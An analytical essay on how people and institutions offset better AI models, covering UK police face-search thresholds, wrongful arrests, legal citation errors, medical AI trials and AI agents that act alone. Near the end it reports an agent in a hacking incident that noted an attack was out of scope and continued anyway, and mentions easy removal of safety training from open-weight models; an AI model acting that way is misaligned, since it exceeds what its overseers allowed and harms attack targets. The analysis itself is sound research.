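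The European Union's AI Act instead requires at least two competent people to separately verify a biometric identification by a system that the Act covers before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include this one, were originally due to apply from August 2026, but Biometric Update reports a provisional agreement to postpone them. The two-person requirement is also a weaker safeguard than Detroit's, because two people who compare the same pair of faces can easily make the same mistake, and neither has to find out where the suspect was.

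Police in Austin and San Francisco got around complete local bans with the help of neighbouring agencies. Those bans restricted who could search, whereas Detroit's corroboration rule applies to the arrest, so police there would still need independent evidence if they borrowed another agency's software.

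## How institutions offset an improvement in the model

The worked example on police searches assumed that when a department gets a better model, nobody changes what they do. But people may well respond in ways that cancel part or all of the improvement. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. An organisation can offset a better model by changing a setting such as the match threshold, using the tool more, or letting its staff put less effort into checking the results.

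Doubling the number of searches is enough to cancel a halving of the error rate. With the figures from the worked example, the wrongful arrests from false matches before and after are

$$10{,}000\times0.4\times0.05\times0.1=20=20{,}000\times0.4\times0.025\times0.1.$$

The police would also find about twice as many culprits, so the better model would do some good. But the city's innocent residents would face the same total risk as before.

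The size of the offset is

$$\text{offset}=1-\frac{\text{actual fall in harm}}{\text{fall expected if nobody changed their behaviour}}.$$

If a better model should have cut wrongful arrests from 20 to 10 but the police still made 16, the offset is 60%, because 6 of the 10 arrests it should have prevented still happened. An offset of 100% means the improvement had no net effect, and a higher figure means it made things worse.

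Unlike increased use, reduced effort has a limit, because officers can't skip corroboration more than 100% of the time. Officers who skip it 10% of the time can cancel a halving of the model's errors by skipping it 20% of the time. Officers who already skip it 60% of the time can't, because going from 60% to 100% is an increase of only two thirds. So reduced effort can undo less of a model's improvement in a careless department.

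### The British threshold reversal

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. Tests had found it more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited use, and the higher threshold lasted about a month.

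The model stayed the same throughout, so the deployer was undoing its own safety improvement. The case still shows how an organisation may react when errors and results both fall.

The test results appeared in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025. The laboratory used the same volunteers and much the same gallery as in its test of the Idemia algorithm. All rows of the table but the last give the share of searches that returned a false candidate when the person in the photograph was not in the gallery. The last row gives the share that found the right person when that person was in the gallery.

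| Person in the photograph | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Right person found, everyone | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

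At 0.80, a search on a Black woman's photograph was almost 100 times as likely to return a false candidate as a search on a White woman's, though that ratio is imprecise because searches on White women produced so few errors. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but nearly three quarters of the searches on Black women returned someone innocent, so a smaller ratio doesn't mean a fairer search. The people at risk are those in the gallery whom the software wrongly lists, most of whom belong to the same group as the person in the photograph.

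The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, a threshold of 0.80 gives 99.0%, so the police probably use about 0.80 or lower.

### Did the forces lose real leads?

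A high threshold loses very few correct matches when the photographs are as good as the laboratory's. At 0.90, the software returned no false candidates and still found the right person in 92% of searches. If police photographs were that good and the council had chosen 0.90, a return rate of 14% would mean that the culprit was in the database in only about 15% of searches. After the change, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning anyone. On these assumptions, about 41 of those 42 had been returning only innocent people.

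Police photographs are often much worse, however, so the forces probably did lose some correct matches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* suggests that correct matches may have been a small part of what they lost. Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches on the national database and a second one used in child abuse investigations, and only 81, about 2%, produced a positive match or lead. Unless Scottish police often fail to record their successes, most possible matches don't produce a lead.

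The complaint about lost leads was probably true but overstated. The forces could see within weeks that their searches were returning less. But people who appear on a candidate list usually never find out, so very few could have complained about being listed.

Outsiders had little chance to object to the reversal. In *Biometrics*, Hanson (2025) told Parliament that Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard of it more than a year later, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In *Police*, Jones (2026), another minister, explained that a chief constable sets the threshold for every force, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office gives no guidance on the figure.

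### Alvi Choudhury

In 2026 police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police had matched him to security footage of the burglar. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had no facial hair, whereas he has a beard. He offered the officers evidence that he had work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they held him for almost ten hours.

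The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. Its spokesperson said that officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment, but they made that assessment after the match, so it was hardly independent evidence. Jones told Parliament that police must pursue additional lines of enquiry before they act on a match, and the force mentioned none in its explanation. An officer had earlier conceded to Choudhury that bias in the software may have played a part.

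Nobody has published Choudhury's similarity score, so it's impossible to say whether the higher threshold would have protected him. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest added another photograph, which makes future searches more likely to return him.

Until then, there had been little official sign of harm. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". When an MP asked in January 2026 for an estimate of how many people the police had misidentified because of the bias, Jones gave no figure and referred to an upcoming inspection.

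The inspectors published their findings in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, they found that officers had in some cases relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks, and that forces did not always log their searches. CaraComp also reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is a higher share than before the threshold rose in 2024, although the inspectors may have counted differently.

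The replacement algorithm, from Idemia, is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early the next year, but in March 2026 Jones said they would take place "in the coming months", as part of a £26 million national system. Forces will be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), more than two years after the warning about the old one.

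Somebody will still have to choose the new algorithm's threshold. If it is high, police forces will again lose some leads from poor photographs, and those that complained in 2024 will have the same reason to complain. The planned laws would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force. They will help with this problem only if the code of practice covers the threshold as well as the algorithm.

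Police already have a limited precedent for such a rule in live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, South Wales Police can lower its usual threshold only if the application gives a full rationale. No judge has to approve the change, but there is at least a record of who wanted it and why.

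### Using the tool more

British police now run face searches much more often. The Home Office upgraded the police database's face-matching algorithm in 2021, and its tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches. Police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, about 250,000 of them in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The civil liberties group Liberty reports that searches almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. If the error rate had halved that year, police would still have received about as many false candidates as the year before.

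The better algorithm is only one possible cause of the growth in searches. The government was already working to increase searching when it commissioned the bias tests in late 2023, so some of the growth came from policy and would probably have happened with the old software too. The extra searches count as offsetting the improvement only if they were a response to it.

Known cases of invented citations in court filings have increased since 2023, even though models have improved. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers in American federal courts already had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred cases in his public database.

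*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 43% of its legal questions, compared with about 17% for the best specialist tools. Those products are now old, and invented cases are only one of the errors counted, but the figures give a sense of scale. If lawyers switched from a general model like GPT-4 to one of the best specialist tools and checked answers as much as before, the number of errors would return to its old level once use had grown two and a half times. AI use in legal work has very probably grown by more than that since early 2023.

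The number of recorded cases also depends on how many get caught:

$$R=F\times h\times u\times d.$$

Here $F$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $h$ the share in which the model invents a citation, $u$ the share of those that nobody corrects before filing, and $d$ the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and someone records. Suppose $F$ triples, $h$ halves, $u$ stays the same, and $d$ doubles because judges and opponents have learned to check citations. Recorded cases then triple, while the number of bad filings rises by only 50%. If $F$ had stayed the same, recorded cases would not have changed, even though the number of bad filings would have halved.

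The database therefore can't show whether better models have failed to help. Many of its entries also involve people who represented themselves. They don't have a lawyer's professional duties, so growth in their use of AI is weak evidence of how well lawyers follow the verification rule.

### Checking less

Automation bias offsets an improvement in the model only if people check less because the model has become better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications with advice from an AI whose quality varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

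A better model can lead to more uncaught errors if its reviewer becomes less attentive. If a model errs in 10% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of cases end with an uncaught error. If a better model errs in 5% of cases but its reviewer, who now expects it to be right, catches only half of the errors, the rate rises to 2.5%. The rate would have fallen to 1% if the reviewer had still caught 80% of the errors, so the reviewer's lower catch rate offsets 150% of the expected improvement.

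*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. The person can learn which choice is best, but learning takes effort, and the effort is wasted if the AI decides. A more reliable AI therefore weakens the person's reason to make that effort. When the organisation needs the effort, it may prefer to leave the decision to the person and invest less in the AI's reliability.

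This result is theoretical and depends on the person contributing something the AI can't. A recruiter who reads the same application as the AI has less to add than a detective with bank records. The result would also be a poor reason to give police a worse face matcher, since a supervisor can demand bank records however good the software is.

### How complete is the offset?

The longest-running argument about offsetting concerns cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that American law had begun to require. Engineers' estimates implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that drivers' responses had cancelled virtually all of the benefit. He also found some evidence that the regulation had traded fewer deaths inside cars for more among pedestrians.

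Later research has not supported Peltzman's result as a general rule. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. A study of Munich taxis came closer to Peltzman's result. Drivers whose cabs had antilock brakes crashed about as often as those without them and drove more aggressively.

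One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel better brakes and trade the added safety for something they want, such as a faster journey. A seat belt changes little about the drive until there is a crash. By this reasoning, organisations should offset an improvement most when their staff notice it and can turn it into something they want. British forces noticed the higher threshold immediately, and they wanted more leads. But a complete offset can't be assumed in advance, and a software update that quietly removed some false candidates might lead to very little offsetting.

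### Measuring the offset

For the British police, the most useful missing figure is the share of possible matches that turn out to be right at each threshold. Forces could get it by logging the threshold and similarity score of every search and recording what the investigation later established. A month of complaints about fewer results can't show how many correct identifications a higher threshold loses or how many suspects it keeps from being wrongly pursued. If the council raised the threshold again, it could do so in some forces chosen at random and compare their correct identifications and wrongly pursued suspects with those in the other forces.

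Courts could remove the effect of better detection by checking every citation in a random sample of each year's filings. They would also need to know which filings involved AI, and whether a lawyer had signed them, to separate growth in AI use from a change in how often people check citations.

A police department could test its corroboration rule by planting false matches. An organisation could also plant them before and after installing a better model to measure any drop in people's effort. It should continue for some months after the installation, since people may need time to learn that the new model is seldom wrong.

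## Medical trials that separate the model from its surroundings

Medical researchers already run the kind of experiment that police departments could run on face searches. They can give a model to a randomly chosen half of the doctors or patients in a hospital and compare the two halves, or keep the same model and change how people use it. Trial data also include everyone for whom nothing went wrong, while most public evidence on face searches comes from arrests that went wrong.

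These trials measure three things. Model accuracy is how often the model is right when researchers give it a case directly. Assisted decisions are what people decide with the model's help, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Final outcomes are what happens to patients' health. For a face search, the equivalents are the matcher's error rate, the detective's decision to seek a warrant, and the arrest.

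### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

A model's accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy of the decisions people make with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants chose what care the person needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

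When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts suggest that right answers were lost both during the conversations and in people's final choices. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. When the models did mention a relevant condition, people left it out of their final lists about half the time. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of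 those in people's final answers, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The experiment also compares better and worse models in the same surroundings. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%. People did about equally well with either model, so they seem to have gained almost nothing from GPT-4o's 16-point advantage.

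Some of the loss still came from the models. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A model that asked better questions would be a better model, even if it scored no higher on written cases. The participants used models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

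Even trained physicians may gain little from using a language model. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through standard diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one.

### One tool in Nairobi, before and after coaching

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since 2024 it has used AI Consult, a tool in which a language model comments on the clinician's notes. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get comments, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff checked the model's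 comments on 100 cases and found none unsafe, but that clinicians often ignored correct advice.

In the second version, from January 2025, the model checks the notes automatically as the clinician fills in each part of the record. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a comment that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

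Penda gave this version to a random half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among the other clinicians, for whom the model ran silently. After a month Penda began coaching. Colleagues in each clinic explained how the tool had helped with real cases, and managers told clinicians how their share of unresolved warnings compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell to 20%, while in the other group it stayed at about 40%.

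Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of visits. The table shows the relative reduction in visits with an error among clinicians who had the tool.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

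The underlying model was GPT-4o, so most of these improvements probably came from what Penda changed around it. Coaching was one change, but during the first month engineers also made the tool faster, because warnings had been arriving too late to be useful, and rewrote its instructions to avoid needless warnings. Nobody randomised the coaching, and by a rough calculation the change in the effect on treatment errors falls just short of statistical significance. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so raters who saw only the notes may have mistaken some better writing for better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

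Two patients died after the model gave warnings that might have saved them. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without the tool and could not see the red warnings. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended oxygen, but the pop-ups were not yet reliable, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice. A more accurate model would not have helped either patient if the warnings never appeared.

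The study found no clear effect on recovery. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool's group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later reports and behavior are also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely than other patients to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

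Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including return visits with unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and deaths. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

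Clinicians with the tool did make better decisions, according to experts who rated their diagnoses and treatment plans. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

The trial can't establish that patients would have benefited if clinicians had followed the tool's advice. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, and treatment failed in only about 2% of patients without the tool. Detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical reference service Epocrates.

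Averages can also hide rare but large benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

### Two hospital alerts

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule rather than a learned model, and looked for a set rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Doctors define the condition by the same rise, so the alert was right almost by definition and a more sophisticated algorithm could hardly have improved on it. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, received dialysis or developed a more severe kidney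 injury, compared with 20.9% of those without.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned model that uses electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial, in Taiwan, covered 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The death rate was 17% lower with alerts, but the reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 30%.

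The two alerts reached doctors in very different ways. Some details of the Taiwanese alert come from *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), which draws on an interview with the lead researcher, Chin Lin.

| | Kidney alert | Electrocardiogram alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Everyone who could write orders for the patient, typically seven people | The patient's doctor |
| How it arrived | A pop-up whenever they opened the record, until they responded | A text message within minutes |
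| Which patients | All who met the definition | About one in ten, those with the highest risk scores |
| What recipients could do | Order low-risk tests from a linked list, or decide on care themselves | Decide on care themselves, after a request to take alerts seriously |
| Change in care | Slightly more fluids, tests and record-keeping | More intensive care for high-risk patients |

The Taiwanese alert looks better designed, since one doctor got a rare message and a clear request to act. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the way the alerts reached people, because the trials also differed in the illness and in the information the alerts gave. The kidney alert repeated what doctors could already see in the blood results, about a condition with no proven treatment. The electrocardiogram model analyzed recordings for subtle signs that doctors usually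 miss, and Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious symptoms benefited most.

It is also uncertain whether the predictions themselves saved lives. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the research, suggested to Merschel that patients may have done better because doctors spent more time with them and ran more tests. A third group, with alerts from a simpler score such as one based on vital signs, would help show what the model added. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the technology.

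A correct alert might even do harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues singled out teaching status only after seeing the results, so chance may explain part of the difference. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson asks whether staff gave too much fluid or got distracted, but says there was no "one clear culprit".

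Later kidney trials give a somewhat cleaner test of whether it helps to tell doctors what to do. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Care changed, but patients did no better. Wilson's team tried alerts for patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. Doctors stopped more of those drugs, and one subgroup had better outcomes, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022).

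Telling doctors what to do seems to help only when the recommended action is good for the patient. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in deaths across 13 studies of kidney alerts, although kidney injuries worsened in fewer patients.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this practice with a procedure in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers. Nearly 106,000 women took part.

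In one trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial changed the software and the reading procedure together, so it can't separate their effects.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

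That fall is also surprisingly small next to the rise in detection. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier may save a life, while finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. Both raise the detection rate, because it is the share of known cancers that screening finds.

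The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence, but no trial of AI in screening had reported them by the end of 2025, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

### How often better performance reached patients

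Of these five trials with real patients (two in Kenya and one each in the United States, Taiwan and Sweden), only the Taiwanese one found a statistically clear improvement in health. Decisions or detection improved much more often. The Kenyan and Swedish trials were small enough that they could have missed health benefits, so these results don't show that four in five medical tools fail to help patients.

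Few researchers have looked for an effect on deaths. When the Taiwanese results appeared in 2024, Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had made reducing deaths its main goal. A later review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, covers seven trials of early detection and prevention of heart disease. It describes consistent improvements in diagnosis but only modest ones in some outcomes, such as deaths.

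These results can't be turned into a general ratio, such as "the institution matters three times as much as the model". Most of the trials compared a tool with no tool, not a better model with a worse one. The value of a better model also depends on what people do with its output. Ignoring harm from false warnings, the number of patients who benefit is roughly

$$B=N\times d\times u\times e,$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and $d$ is the share with a problem that the model spots and staff would have missed. The factor $u$ is the share of those warnings that staff act on, and $e$ is the share of patients who avoid serious harm when they do.

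Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, the model detects a missed problem in 2% of them, staff act on 20% of the warnings, and acting on a warning helps the patient one time in ten. Four patients would benefit, and a model that detected twice as many problems would help four more. If coaching had already raised the share of warnings staff act on to 60%, the same better model would help 12 more. If acting on a warning does no good, as may have been true of the kidney alert, patients won't benefit from a better model or from staff acting on more warnings.

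In these clinics, a better model helps more when staff act on its output more often. The worked example on police searches gave a similar result for a less welcome reason, since the matcher's accuracy mattered most where officers acted on matches without checking them. But the remedy at Penda was for staff to act on more of the model's warnings, whereas the police need detectives to drop more of the suspects the model suggests.

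## What changes when the model acts instead of advising

In the police departments and the Kenyan clinics, a person decided what to do with the model's output, but an AI agent can often act without waiting for anyone. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, points out that models now answer emails, trade stocks, make purchases and control physical systems. The case for improving the model itself is strongest here, because a bad choice by the model can lead to a bad outcome before anyone has a chance to intervene.

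### Fewer people in the chain

A sergeant, an investigating officer, a witness and a judge all had a chance to stop Robert Dillon's wrongful arrest. None of them did, but such checks sometimes work, and a deployer loses them when it lets a model act alone.

As an invented example, suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of 10,000 tasks, and each human reviewer misses 20% of those mistakes.

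| People who check each task | Harmful outcomes | Outcomes prevented by halving the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

The same improvement in the model prevents 125 times as much harm with no reviewers as with three, so the model's component importance rises as reviewers are removed. But adding one reviewer to an unsupervised agent would prevent 80 harmful outcomes, which is more than halving the agent's errors would prevent. The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. In a face search they often don't, so losing a reviewer there would matter less than the table suggests.

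A developer can also correct a model much faster than anyone can reform thousands of organisations. The settlement that changed Detroit's rules came about four years after Robert Williams's arrest, and it binds only Detroit. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, one update, good or bad, reaches every customer. But customers who install the software themselves may wait a long time, like the British police forces that can't replace their biased algorithm until 2027.

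Unlike most software, a model can also refuse to take part. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution's passage on refusal. According to that passage, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law.

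The reasoning is that people who wanted to seize power have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI agents do that work instead, this check disappears unless the agents refuse too.

### Warnings and refusals

A warning works only if somebody acts on it. Police in St. Louis and Jacksonville Beach had written policies warning them not to rely on face search results, but they still arrested Christopher Gatlin and Dillon. At first, clinicians at Penda who could see the model's red warnings left about as many unresolved as clinicians who couldn't see them.

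Withholding an answer is a much stronger check than attaching advice to it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's diligence. A detective can ignore a caveat printed under a man's name and arrest him anyway, but if the search returns no candidate, the detective has no match to act on.

But it works only while it stays switched on. British police chiefs dropped their higher match threshold after about a month. A deployer can't as easily reverse a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. But Großmann cites evidence that people can remove safety training relatively easily from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

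Refusals also block good uses. The higher British threshold probably removed some correct matches that the police would still have seen with a warning. So it makes sense to reserve refusals for cases where the likely harm is severe or the user can't judge the answer.

An agent may recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. Großmann reports that in the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, one agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

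### Three objections to relying on refusal

A deployer whose model refuses can try another one. Gleave, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that people are only as safe as the least safe model, now that several countries have leading AI developers. If models refuse a share $r$ of harmful requests, and a share $w$ of the people they turn away succeed with a different model, harm falls by

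$$r(1-w).$$

With $r$ at 90% and $w$ at 80%, it falls by only 18%.

The comparison with soldiers is weak here because a model, unlike a soldier, can be copied. A general who finds one obedient model can run as many copies as he can afford, so refusal would stop a determined group only if nearly every capable model refused. Gleave proposes developing safety techniques so good that using them gives a company a competitive advantage.

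But refusal should work better against carelessness than against bad intentions, and the police in the wrongful arrest cases were not determined to jail innocent people. If the program had returned nobody for Matthew Shute's blurred picture of a masked man, he might have tried another still or gone back to the homeless shelters.

Another objection is that a model needs some legitimate authority to obstruct an institution. An article in Lawfare asks who has the power to confer constitutional authority. A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. If many organisations came to depend on one model, a private company would decide which of their lawful requests to refuse.

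Declining to help is much less drastic than overruling someone, and Anthropic asks Claude only to decline. *Claude’s new constitution* says Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* says Claude is expected to do no more than conscientiously object when it disagrees with Anthropic. So an agent could decline to write a warrant application, which the police could then write themselves, but it shouldn't secretly delete the case file.

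This reply becomes weaker as fewer people remain in the chain. If nobody in the department still knows how to write a warrant application, the model's refusal to write one is nearly a veto. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* also says it is extremely unclear how Claude should act when the people instructing it have no legitimate authority.

The remaining objection is that a model often doesn't know enough about a request to judge whether to refuse it.

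### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this lack of context in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. The argument is mainly about misuse and goes roughly as follows.

1. Whether a model's output causes harm depends on how and where someone uses it.
2. The model often can't see that context, and a person with bad intentions can hide it.
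3. Without the context, the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to refuse both or answer both.
4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails as well, so email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences. Refusing to write anything false would not be enough either. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

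The first premise is hard to deny, since Jason Vernau went to jail after he was correctly matched to the wrong video. The third premise is too strict as a general rule, because a model can act on partial evidence. For example, a request for ten thousand emails in a bank's name, each addressed to a different pensioner, is suspicious even if the model never sees the web page.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse, and they don't consider model alignment useless.

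Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either kind are unhelpful. His position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the titles suggest. All three accept that safety is sometimes a model property and often isn't, and they disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are.

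Agents probably make them more common by weakening the second premise. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign builds the web page, sends the emails and collects the passwords, so it has the context that a model writing a single email lacks. A criminal can still hide the purpose by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces, but an honest organisation has no reason to do that. If an agent had handled Dillon's whole investigation, the negative licence plate search would have been in the same file as the warrant application, and the agent could have refused to write an application that left it out.

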